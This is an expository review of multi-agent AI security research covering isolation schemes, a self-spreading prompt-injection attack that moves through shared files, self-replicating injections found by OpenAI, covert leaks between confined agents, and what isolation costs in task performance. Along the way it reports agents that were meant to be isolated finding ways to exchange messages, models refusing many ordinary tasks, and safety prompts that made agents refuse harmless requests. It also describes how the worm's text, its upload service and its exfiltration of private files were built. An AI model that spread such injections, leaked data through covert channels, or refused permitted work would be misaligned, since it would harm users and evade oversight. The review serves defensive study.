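Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only trees, in which every agent but the root has one parent and agents communicate only through calls and replies. Many systems also have shared memory, or let agents write to one another as equals. Peters-Gill and colleagues think their approach could extend to an agent with several parents if the agent started afresh for each parent. An agent that kept its earlier conversations would have to exclude any untrusted text in them from later planning.

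In a system without a single chain of command, no agent's plan can include every other agent's plan. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a design that tracks untrusted data across messages and delegated tasks, and delays sensitive actions until it has checked the whole path from source to action. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, also recommends judging a system by whether an attacker's influence can travel all the way to a harmful effect.

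Multi-CaMeL is harder to rely on when agents come from different companies, because it works only if the receiving agent's software keeps the variables away from its planning model. An A2A message can carry text and structured data as separate parts, but a purchasing office that rents its mail agent can't see whether the vendor's software puts both into the same context. Control-flow integrity also depends on trusted descriptions of tools and agents, and the vendor writes the Agent Card that describes its own agent.

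Signed messages have the same weakness as signed Agent Cards. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) reports that a system that checks every protected action can reject all invalid proofs, but a compromised agent with a valid key can still sign a false statement that satisfies the policy. Similarly, a dishonest mail vendor could label a supplier's text as the manager's own instruction.

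## How attacks and information cross between isolated agents

Multi-CaMeL protects the requests that agents send one another. Even when agents send no requests, their users still exchange files, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) tests whether an attack can travel through those files alone. In its simulations, each person has an assistant with a private memory and a private folder. The assistants cannot message one another or read one another's memory, and they act only when their own user asks them to read, write or edit a file.

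### From file to memory to file

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise a report that contains a hostile instruction. The assistant writes the summary but also saves the instruction in its memory as if it were one of Alice's preferences. A week later, Alice asks for a handover note for Bob, and the assistant retrieves the false preference and includes it. Bob's assistant reads the note and saves the instruction too, and the next file it writes may infect someone else's assistant. In AgentWorm and Prompt Infection, the agents sent the attack to each other, whereas here Alice delivers it herself by sharing an ordinary document.

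The attack text combines a goal with instructions for remembering it and passing it on. The goals in the tests ranged from planting a false claim that the user prefers Coca-Cola to repeatedly running the attacker's software. Assistants tend to shorten or reword what they save, so in the main version of the attack, an infected assistant uploads each file it writes to a service run by the attacker, which inserts a fresh copy of the full text and returns the file. The assistant still has to remember the goal, write it into the file and upload it, but small copying errors no longer build up from one file to the next.

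The researchers built 36 test settings covering private life and work such as customer support and hospital operations. Each had 3 to 12 people and lasted 10 to 20 time steps. At the start, one person's folder contained a poisoned file, and all other files and all memories were clean. All the assistants ran on OpenClaw, which by default lets an agent save anything to memory unchecked. For each target model, an AI agent with some human guidance had refined the attack's wording by trial and error in 12 other settings. The researchers then tested the attack on new people, files and goals without changing the wording, running each setting twice per model.

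An assistant counted as goal-infected if its memory contained the attacker's goal, and as fully infected if it also contained enough of the instructions to pass the attack on. Depth was measured in hops. The original file infects an assistant at hop 1, a file written by that assistant infects another at hop 2, and so on. The survival S(h) is the share of runs in which the attack reached at least hop h.

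| Model | Goal-infected | Fully infected | S(1) | S(2) | S(3) | S(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Private memory and the lack of messaging did little to contain the attack on the two weaker models. Assistants that saved the goal kept it, with no measurable loss over 15 time steps. Clean assistants that read an infected file picked up the goal 69% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna and every time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The goal was most often lost when infected assistants wrote new files. Assistants running on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro included it in 83% to 86% of new files, and those on the other two models did so about half as often.

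Many of the goals were harmless preferences, which a model has little reason to reject. With only dangerous goals, such as muting security alerts or secretly copying emails to an outsider, the share of goal-infected assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 38% to 27%, and survival to hop 4 fell from 0.24 to 0.08. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the attack still reached 91% of assistants.

### A formula for survival

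If every hop has the same chance p of leading to another, survival follows a simple formula:

S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1)

For GPT-5.6 Luna, S(1) is 0.80 and the researchers estimate p at 0.71. The formula gives 0.57 at hop 2 and 0.40 at hop 3, which match the observed values exactly. At hop 4 it gives 0.80 × 0.71³, or about 0.29, but only 0.24 of the runs reached that hop.

The gap arises at least partly because some runs ended while the attack was still spreading. The observed figure counts such a chain as one that never reached hop 4, although it might have done so with more time. The estimate of p corrects for this:

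p = E / (E + D)

E is the total number of hops that chains make after their first, and D is the number of chains that die out before the run ends. If a chain is still going when the run ends, its hops count toward E, but the chain doesn't count toward D. Suppose ten chains make a total of 20 hops after their first, and two are still going when the run ends. Then p is 20/(20 + 8), or 0.71. Counting all ten chains in D would give 20/30, or 0.67.

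The researchers treated a chain as cut short if it had infected every assistant, or if it reached its deepest hop within three time steps of the end. Using two or four steps instead of three changed the estimates by at most 0.04. Deep chains take longer, so they are more likely to run out of time, which fits the formula's success at hops 2 and 3. However, p itself may also fall at later hops, for example because fewer clean assistants remain, and the formula does not include this effect.

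The correction matters most for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where 65 of 69 chains were cut short by the end of the run. Its estimated p of 0.98 gives a survival of 0.94 at hop 4, compared with 0.76 observed. The share of surviving chains halves about every two hops when p is 0.71, but takes about 34 hops to halve when p is 0.98, far more than could be observed in a group of 12 assistants.

### Thirty assistants

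To allow longer chains, the researchers built three settings, each with 30 people, up to 60 time steps and three poisoned files, and ran each model once per setting. The attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna, 77% to 97% on Kimi-K2.6, and 90% to 100% on the other two models. The longest traced chain had eight hops and occurred on Kimi-K2.6, one of the two more resistant models.

Some files kept infecting assistants long after they were written. One file that a DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistant wrote at step 5 directly infected 14 other assistants over the next 41 steps. Directly or through those assistants, it caused 22 of the 30 infections in that run. In another run, the first assistant to read a poisoned file did not save the goal, but three others later read the same file and did. A clean-up therefore has to cover both memory and files, because an infected file can reinfect an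 assistant whose memory has been reset, and deleting the files doesn't remove an instruction already in memory.

Just over half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the fifth that infected the most caused 69% of all transmissions. The top three were each the most widely read assistant in their run, so an organisation that cannot scan every file could start with the files opened by the most people.

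How well these figures apply to a real office depends on how people share files there. The researchers designed the large networks so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone, and in the smaller settings the first poisoned file could reach every assistant. They also fixed the users' tasks in advance, so no simulated user could notice an odd paragraph at the end of a handover note and delete it. The tests show that private memory alone isn't a reliable defense, but they probably exaggerate how far an attack would spread among attentive people.

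### Without the attacker's service

The main attack works only if assistants can send files to an outside service. OpenClaw's web tool can contact any public address by default, but a company can block this. *Share-Borne AI Virus* therefore includes a version of the attack that doesn't use an outside service, in which assistants have to remember and copy the full text themselves.

The test of this version covered one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 settings. The attack fully infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, reached hop 2 in 30%, hop 3 in 12% and hop 4 in 5%. On average, 21% of assistants became fully infected. The attack mostly died out because assistants omitted it, rather than rewording it as in AgentWorm. Assistants with the text in memory left it out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the next two. When they did copy it, the instructions for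 passing on the attack survived word for word in 72% to 80% of the copies.

The type of work also mattered. The attack reached a second assistant in half of the hospital runs but only a tenth of the personal productivity runs. The researchers think the attack's text fits more naturally into formal briefings than into conversational tasks.

Blocking outside services appears to help a great deal, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the researchers did not test any model with both versions of the attack. It may also be possible to improve the unaided attack. None of the revisions they tried beat the original wording, but they searched much less than they did for the main attack.

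### The cost of attacking stronger models

The researchers refined the wording of the main attack until it reached a second assistant in more than half of trials. This took 109 trial runs and $1.71 in target-model fees on GPT-OSS-120B, 372 runs and $33.18 on Kimi-K2.6, 932 runs and $89.44 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 4,002 runs and $198.58 on GPT-5.6 Luna. An attacker could clearly afford these fees, though they exclude the cost of the AI agent that searched for the wording.

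The researchers also tried Grok 4.6, the only frontier-class model in the study, but stopped after 571 runs because of the cost. By then the attack reached a second assistant about 20% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate was about 10% after a similar number of runs, then stayed near zero for roughly 1,500 more before the search began to succeed. The researchers infer from this that a more robust model makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

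That seems plausible, but it rests largely on one model's search history, and nobody knows how many runs GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5.1 would require. Resistance also matters after the first infection. In the 30-person runs, 17 assistants read at least one infected file without becoming infected, and 15 of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Every assistant in a given run used the same model, and the attack's wording was specific to that model. The study did not test an office where people use assistants from several companies, in which one text would have to work on all of them.

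### Checks on memory and outgoing traffic

An assistant can pass the attack on only after saving it, so one defence is to check each note before it enters memory. The researchers used a commercial classifier to check lists of saved memories for signs of prompt injection. It flagged all 104 infected lists from the main attack and none of 104 ordinary ones. But it also flagged all 24 lists that contained harmless instructions, such as a user telling the assistant to always confirm the total before ordering.

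Most of these false alarms disappeared when the researchers asked the classifier whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. It then flagged only four of the 24 harmless lists and still caught every infected list from the main attack. It remained poor at spotting false claims with no instruction attached. With the original question, it caught only one of five, and Torres and colleagues saw a similar weakness in filters that look for commands. A bare claim lacks the instructions that make the attack spread, but it could still mislead the assistant that saved it.

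The classifier also has to infer an instruction's origin from its wording, because a plain text file that Alice emails to Bob has no provenance record, unlike a value in multi-CaMeL. The results come from memories that assistants had already saved, under attacks not designed to fool the classifier. It caught all 12 paraphrased versions, which is encouraging, but an attacker willing to run 4,000 trials against a model could run as many against a classifier.

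The researchers suggest restricting outgoing traffic to a list of permitted addresses, or asking the user before an assistant uploads anything to a new one. Either could stop the main attack if users don't approve the upload out of habit, but not the unaided version, which needs no connection beyond the files people already share.

### Self-copying injections at OpenAI

While attacking its own models, OpenAI found prompt injections that copy themselves. The injections came from work with GPT-Red, which OpenAI uses in training its models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company made the first discovery on June 27 and disclosed it on September 25.

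In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant. The email contained a hidden request to reply in Spanish and quote the entire message. The agent did both, so its reply carried the same request to the next reader. In another example, a fake system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file.

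OpenAI gave the attacker the additional goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report. "Share-Borne AI Virus" says such injections emerged during adversarial training, which could suggest that they arose by themselves. The email and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and a longer attack through Slack messages worked on GPT-5.5.

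OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tool calls. Cross points out that OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the text, not a chain of agents. The examples confirm that an agent can copy an attack into its ordinary output, but only the simulations with shared files show the cycle repeating many times. OpenAI now includes self-copying among the goals it trains future models to resist.

### Lampson's confinement problem

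The attack on shared files also leaked information. Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants uploaded at least one file to the attacker's service, exposing files from private folders. Controls on outgoing traffic can stop these uploads, but the information an agent reveals through the outputs its job requires is much harder to control.

Lampson's 1973 confinement problem concerns this kind of leak. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) restates it with three parties: a customer, a service program and the program's owner. The customer gives the program confidential data and has to pay for the work, so the owner must receive a copy of the bill. Lampson asked whether anyone could guarantee, without making the service less useful, that the owner learned nothing about the data.

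A purchasing office might run a rented mail agent on its own computers and pay the vendor each month for the work done. The vendor never sees the emails, but if the agent draws up the bill, the exact amount could depend on something the agent has read, and so leak information about it to the vendor. Access rules can't prevent this, because the agent needs the emails and the vendor is entitled to the bill. Lampson called such an unintended route a covert channel.

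The best remedy is to remove the channel. For example, the office could count the emails and calculate the bill itself, so that the vendor can only accept or reject it. Lampson doubted that anyone could find and remove every such channel in even a moderately complicated system. Where a channel has to remain, he advised reducing the amount of information it can carry as much as possible while keeping the service useful.

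A limit on capacity also limits the total leak. If each bill can carry at most C bits, a vendor that receives n bills can learn at most C × n bits about the emails. With four bits per bill and 12 bills a year, that is 48 bits a year, enough for about six letters of plain text, which seems negligible compared with a folder full of quotes.

### When one bit is enough

Schroeder de Witt accepts the 48-bit limit but denies that it limits the harm to the customer. Suppose the vendor is secretly helping one of the suppliers, which wants to know whether any competitor has bid less. The answer takes only one bit, even though the competitors' quotes contain far more than 48.

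An ordinary program has no reason to single out that answer, so anything its bills happen to reveal will probably be arbitrary data. Schroeder de Witt is concerned with strategic senders and receivers, meaning programs that can reason about what a message will convey and make possible. If both know enough to infer that the lowest bid is what matters, they don't need to use any of the channel's capacity to agree on the question, and a single bit can give the answer.

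The argument assumes that the customer can't inspect the program or calculate the bill herself and can check only that the amount is roughly plausible, so some reliable signal remains. It also assumes that the confidential data contains a short fact whose disclosure would be very harmful, that both sides recognise this fact as the important one, and that the agents' own goals do not stop them from causing the harm.

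Schroeder de Witt thinks that systems of capable language-model agents broadly meet these conditions, because nobody can fully specify or certify the agents' behaviour and the agents share a great deal of knowledge about the world. The argument is theoretical, and the paper includes no experiment showing that two current models would choose the same fact without discussing it. An attacker might not need the models to do this if hostile text can reach the confined agent, because that text could name the fact the attacker wants.

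Agents may also seek contact with one another. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Their channel could carry far more than one bit, so the case is little evidence about narrow channels, but it is a reason not to assume that isolated agents will stay passive.

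Schroeder de Witt accepts that shared knowledge works like a codebook, letting the agents compress their message, which the classical theory already allows for. He is concerned about the choice of what to compress, since a strategic sender can use the whole budget on whatever does the most damage.

A limit on leaked bits still supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

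- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Entropy measures how uncertain a fact is before anyone reveals it. For a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability q, it is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

If there is an even chance that a competitor has bid less, learning whether it did reveals one bit of information on average. If 1% of a medical agent's patients have a certain diagnosis, learning whether a given patient has it reveals only about 0.08 bits on average. Rare facts therefore need a tighter limit on leaked information, and revealing them may also do more harm. The limit must apply to the total across all messages, because a leak of 0.001 bits per message can add up to 0.08 bits after 80 messages.

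A channel may leak too much even when its capacity is below the entropy of the harmful fact. If the fact is equally likely to be true or false, a receiver with 0.9 bits of information about it could still guess correctly nearly 99% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt requires the channel to carry almost no information about the fact, and this stricter standard seems safer.

Capacity limits work much better when an attacker must leak a lot of data to do harm. A thief who wants 10,000 customer addresses gains almost nothing from 48 bits. The purchasing office could therefore judge each confined agent by the most damaging short answer it could give, as well as by how much data it could leak.

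More capable monitoring would help reduce a channel's capacity, but Schroeder de Witt doubts that it would restore the link between capacity and harm, because more capable agents also become better at using the remaining capacity. He concludes that designers may have to limit the harm directly. The purchasing office could do this by having ordinary software attach the summary of quotes to the email, so that the mail agent's model never reads the bids. If the agent must read them, the office could hold back its bill until the bidding has closed, when the supplier can no longer use the answer to change its price.

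## What strict isolation costs in task performance

Strict isolation can lower task success in three ways. An agent may lack information that another agent has, such as a delivery date that the document agent read but did not report. An agent may also make a mistake that no other agent sees enough to correct. For example, a mail agent that never reads the bids cannot leak them, but it also cannot notice that the summary it sends gives one price in the wrong currency. Finally, if a system plans every step before opening any file, its plan may have no step for fetching a separate price list that a quote refers to.

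### What messages leave out

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect some loss of information. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C the full context of a single agent, and M the messages that the agents in a team pass on instead. If M derives entirely from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary of the quotes can't reveal more about which supplier is cheapest than the quotes themselves do. A single agent that makes perfect use of its context will therefore do at least as well as a team that works from summaries.

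Real models use their context imperfectly. A model may overlook a price on the fortieth page of a long document but use it correctly when it appears in a one-line summary. A team's messages may also contain material a single agent would not have found, because three agents searching separately can open more documents than one has time for. The inequality explains why splitting up a fixed body of text loses information, but experiments are needed to show whether teams do worse overall.

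### One agent against three separate ones

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, since revised) compared five architectures on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations. Every architecture had the same prompts, tools and overall computing budget.

One architecture was a single agent. In the independent design, three agents worked without contact, which amounts to strict isolation, and an aggregator combined their outputs. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directed three agents over several rounds. In the decentralised design, three agents debated one another. The hybrid design combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents.

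The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change from that rate in the independent and centralised designs. On planning, for example, a change of −70% means success fell from 56.8% to 17.0%.

| Type of task | Single agent | Independent agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
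| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Separate agents did much better than a single agent on financial analysis. Questions about a company divide naturally into news, regulatory filings and business operations, and a single agent that worked through these one at a time tended to search too narrowly. Three agents can cover more sources even without communicating, although they did even better with an orchestrator.

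The clearest evidence that isolation hurts performance comes from web research. Independent agents had a success rate more than a third lower than the single agent's, while agents with an orchestrator did no worse than the single agent and agents that debated did 9.2% better. Command-line tasks were the only ones in the table where independent agents did better than those with an orchestrator, but this evidence is much weaker. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per configuration, and the 1.7% gain amounts to 0.6 percentage points.

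Kim and colleagues give average success rates of 37.0% for independent agents and 46.6% for a single agent. These figures match the averages of the first four rows of the table. Across all six rows, the averages are about 38.0% and 45.5%, which reduces the gap from 9.6 to about 7.5 percentage points.

The researchers also classified the errors in the agents' logs. One category, context omission, is when an agent fails to use established information that it needs for the next step. The rate was 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for agents that debated and 8.3% for agents with an orchestrator. Single agents, which had the whole task in one context, ranged from 15.8% to 25.2%, so the independent agents did no worse than some of them. Communication seems to have helped partly by reminding agents of information they already had.

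### The 17-fold error figure

In the paper, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with an orchestrator. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that isolated teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, so a team that failed every task would have a failure rate only 1.87 times as high.

Kim and colleagues define a separate measure for failed tasks:

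task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate.

The ratio of average success rates is about 1.18 for independent agents (0.630 / 0.534) and about 1.01 for agents with an orchestrator (0.537 / 0.534). The paper puts overall task-level amplification at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

The amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates, based on the text in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Amplification can be large even when the number of failed tasks hardly changes, because a single mistake can cause a lot of wasted work in a run that eventually succeeds or would have failed anyway.

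The meaning of the log-level figure is also unclear for agents that do not coordinate. The independent agents sent no messages, and the paper's classification gives them a coordination failure rate of 0%. Kim and colleagues describe the underlying problem as individual mistakes that reach the final output because nobody checks them. Log-level amplification had no significant effect by itself when they used it to predict success across the 260 configurations (p = 0.66). They suggest that efficiency explains the differences better, but they calculate efficiency by dividing the success rate by the relative number of turns, so it cannot independently explain success.

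In the error classification, agents contradicted themselves or their own premises at a rate of 16.8% in the independent design and 9.1% with an orchestrator. Numerical errors fell less, from 23.2% to 18.3%. A second agent could have caught many of these mistakes, but the independent design had no agent assigned to look for them.

### Other causes of the loss

The lack of checking was a choice in the experiment, and isolation does not require it. Kim and colleagues let the aggregator join the three outputs but barred it from comparing them or taking a vote, so that any difference in performance would come from parallel work alone. A more practical design could keep the agents separate and still compare their answers, as Wang and colleagues' SecMAS does. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of isolation and a lack of checking, and it probably overstates how much isolation reduces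 performance where answers are easy to compare.

Every team did worse than the single agent on the planning tasks, which involved making objects in the game Minecraft, and this suggests another cause. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The extra messages used up the budget without helping with the task.

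The best team on these tasks, the hybrid, succeeded 34.6% of the time, 22.2 percentage points below the single agent. The independent agents were 39.8 points below it, so more than half of their loss remained even when agents communicated extensively. Dividing a short sequence of dependent steps among several agents works poorly whether or not they can communicate.

The fixed budget also affects performance, since each of three agents gets fewer steps than one agent working alone. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) separates the effects of budget and communication in two games, SB26 and LP85, by comparing five communicating agents with the best of five independent agents and with one agent that has five times the usual number of actions. Because the paper uses the best independent result, a bad aggregator cannot explain the difference between the communicating and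 independent agents.

On SB26, the communicating team solved the final level in 15% of trials, compared with about 8% for the independent agents and none for the single agent. On LP85, the team solved the final level in 65% of trials, while the independent agents fell to zero by the fourth level and the single agent never got above 10%. But when the researchers cut each team member's budget to a fifth, the team did worse on both games than a single agent with the same total budget. The researchers chose these games because communication helped in them, so the benefit will not be as large on every task. Still, isolation may reduce performance more when agents have enough time to discover something worth sharing.

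The results were partly different when Kim and colleagues repeated the web research tests with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Independent agents did worse than a single agent on GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%) but slightly better on the two Gemini models (40% against 36% and 36% against 34%). Each configuration used about 100 tasks, so the Gemini gains could easily be chance. On each model, the best design that let agents communicate scored 48% to 50%, 10 to 13 points above the independent agents.

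Kim and colleagues found that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, and of their results, this one held up best in statistical checks. As models improve, more tasks will pass that point, and a firm that divides such a task for security will have less reason to expect a performance gain to offset the losses from isolation.

### Two agents in one codebase

Agents can also be isolated unintentionally, for example when two developers each ask their own agent to change the same program. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, using 155 pairs of requests. A single developer could satisfy both requests in each pair.

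In 85 contradictory pairs, both requests affect the same code, and combining two correct solutions fails. Suppose one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants the option to sort it in descending order. Each agent can replace the same line with a version that works for its own developer, but the program needs a line that does both. In the other 70 pairs, which are complementary, the agents write separate pieces that have to fit together. If one piece returns data in a format the other can't handle, the program fails even though the agents edited different lines.

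The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests. The last column gives token use on contradictory pairs, relative to one agent that knows both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
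| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two agents at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |

The scoring was lenient toward the agents that worked at the same time. The researchers combined each pair of changes in three ways, one of which used a model to resolve conflicts, and counted a success if any of the three worked.

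Some of these failures might reflect difficult programming, so the researchers also gave the agents the tests used for scoring. With the tests, one agent satisfied both contradictory requests 98% of the time. Two agents unaware of each other, each with the tests for its own request, succeeded 38% of the time. Since one agent could solve almost every pair, most of the 60-point gap must come from dividing the work.

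In 58% of the logged contradictory failures among agents working at the same time, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed both sets. In complementary pairs, the most common problem was that the two pieces merged without conflict but used different names, data formats or ways to call a function, which an agent cannot detect by checking only its own work.

Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and neither did giving them an ordinary message channel on contradictory pairs. Success was much higher when each agent also received the other's request word for word, with an instruction to communicate and solve both problems together. This suggests that the agents' main problem was not knowing what the other developer wanted, and that they were bad at finding out by themselves.

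A single hand-off, in which the second agent started from the first agent's finished code, raised success on contradictory pairs from 16% to 54%. This recovered 38 of the 46 points lost and used almost the same number of tokens. Across six combinations of open-weight models and agent software, the average success rate was 60% for one agent, 19% for two unaware agents and 60% after a hand-off. Giving each agent a second turn used considerably more tokens and did not significantly improve the results.

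However, the second agent sometimes overwrote the first one's work. With Claude Opus 4.8, this happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs. Both requests succeeded in 26% of the runs with overwriting and 55% of those without. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made the problem worse. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents with the history often compared the earlier edits with their own request, judged them to be mistaken attempts, and replaced them. Agents without the history sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it.

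A hand-off also gives up some of isolation's security, because the second agent reads files that the first one wrote, and the experiments with infected files showed that an attack can spread through files alone. Hand-offs also take longer because each agent has to wait for the one before it, which becomes impractical with hundreds of agents.

The benchmark contains only requests that interact. If one developer updates a version number and another changes a limit in an unrelated file, their agents can work separately without performing any worse. The figures therefore show how much isolation can reduce performance when tasks depend on each other, and the average reduction across a real codebase would be smaller. In the purchasing office, two agents could safely summarise quotes for two unrelated purchases without seeing each other's work, but they would need to coordinate if both purchases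 came out of the same budget.

### Plans made before seeing the data

Under CaMeL, the planning model has to commit to a whole program before any tool returns a result, and multi-CaMeL also restricts requests between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested how these restrictions affect ordinary work, with no attacks, on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents.

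| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

On average, protecting each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points, and protecting the boundary between agents lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the same two protections lowered it by an average of 13.4 and 0.85 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models lose less performance under the restrictions.

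The two strongest models differed considerably, though. When each agent ran CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost only 5.4 points, while Fable 5 lost 21.4, about as much as the average model. The additional effect of multi-CaMeL also varied, from a gain of 6.3 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to a loss of 16.1 on GPT-4.1. The researchers note that the confidence intervals for the two versions of CaMeL overlap on every model, but this does not rule out a real difference. With 112 tasks per model, a fall as large as GPT-4.1's would be unusual by chance alone.

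Multi-CaMeL reduced task success more on MultiAgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test attacks. Without attacks, average task success was 67.6% with no CaMeL, 44.1% with CaMeL in each agent and 35.5% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 fell from 86.6% to 73.2% and then to 66.0%. Fable 5 fell from 69.1% to 53.6% and then to 52.6%, but it refused many of these tasks. On the 45 tasks it did not refuse, its success fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with CaMeL in each agent and did not fall further with multi-CaMeL. Moving from CaMeL in each agent to multi-CaMeL thus seems to reduce task success very little on one benchmark and moderately on the other, at least for GPT-5.5.

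Most of the failures happened because the task needed a step that became apparent only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent can read the result and add the step, but a CaMeL agent can take that step only if the code written by the planning model already includes a branch for it.

In one AssetOpsBench task, a user asked which sensors on a chiller, a large cooling machine, might reveal that its compressor was overheating. Fable 5 wrote a program that requested a list of the chiller's sensors from one agent and passed it unread to a second agent, which had to pick out the relevant ones. Such foresight also meant including a simpler request to use if the second agent reported an error. The second agent succeeded, and the system named 10 of the 12 sensors as potentially relevant. The program could not have responded to a problem that Fable 5 had not anticipated.

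Sub-agents also sometimes returned data for a close match when they could not find data for the exact machine or dates requested. The orchestrator's program did not check for this and used the wrong data. In the purchasing office, the manager might ask for this week's quotes, and the document agent might return last week's quote from a supplier that had not sent a new one. An orchestrator that read the reply could spot the old date, but under CaMeL its planning model never sees the reply. The planning model can reduce this risk by adding a date check to its program if it anticipates the problem.

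The planning model has to write code that extracts, say, a temperature from a tool's output before it has seen any output. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the systems needed a full description of each tool's output format to achieve reasonable results, so they added these descriptions to both benchmarks. They regard this as modest work that a developer does once for each set of tools. That seems fair for a purchasing office with a dozen tools, but it would be harder for an agent that regularly has to use unfamiliar ones.

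The measured losses may be somewhat too small. In 29 of the 141 AssetOpsBench tasks, the necessary data did not exist, so the scoring model had to judge how well each system reported an unavoidable failure. The researchers removed these tasks, which makes the scores more reliable but also excludes situations in which an agent has to notice that something is missing. Fixed plans are badly suited to those situations. A task can also count as completed when the work is poor. The system that praised Dora's and Eve's websites before reading them sent both messages, and the researchers describe the task as completed.

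### Defences that make agents less cooperative

Security measures can also reduce performance when they leave agents in contact but make them trust one another less. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to measure this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After normal work had begun, they sent one agent a malicious instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. The instruction could spread as agents passed versions of it to one another.

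The researchers tried two types of defence, neither of which isolated the agents. One added safety instructions to each agent's prompt. The other, which they call a vaccine, put a false memory of safely handling an unrelated malicious request into each agent's history. Each type had a passive version, which encouraged agents to be wary or refuse, and an active version, which also encouraged them to stop the attack from spreading.

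Peigné and colleagues measured cooperation by giving agents harmless but unusual instructions and recording how often they complied. The table gives averages for five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
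| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions prevented about half of the explosions, but they also made agents refuse many harmless requests. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no explosions with either the passive or the active instructions, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive instructions and to 16.7% with the active ones. Testing only attacks would have missed this drop and made both sets of instructions look like perfect defences for that model.

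The active vaccine prevented slightly more explosions than the instructions and had no measurable effect on cooperation, so the "tax" in the paper's title depended on the choice of defence. An example may have shown the agents what to refuse more precisely than a general warning did.

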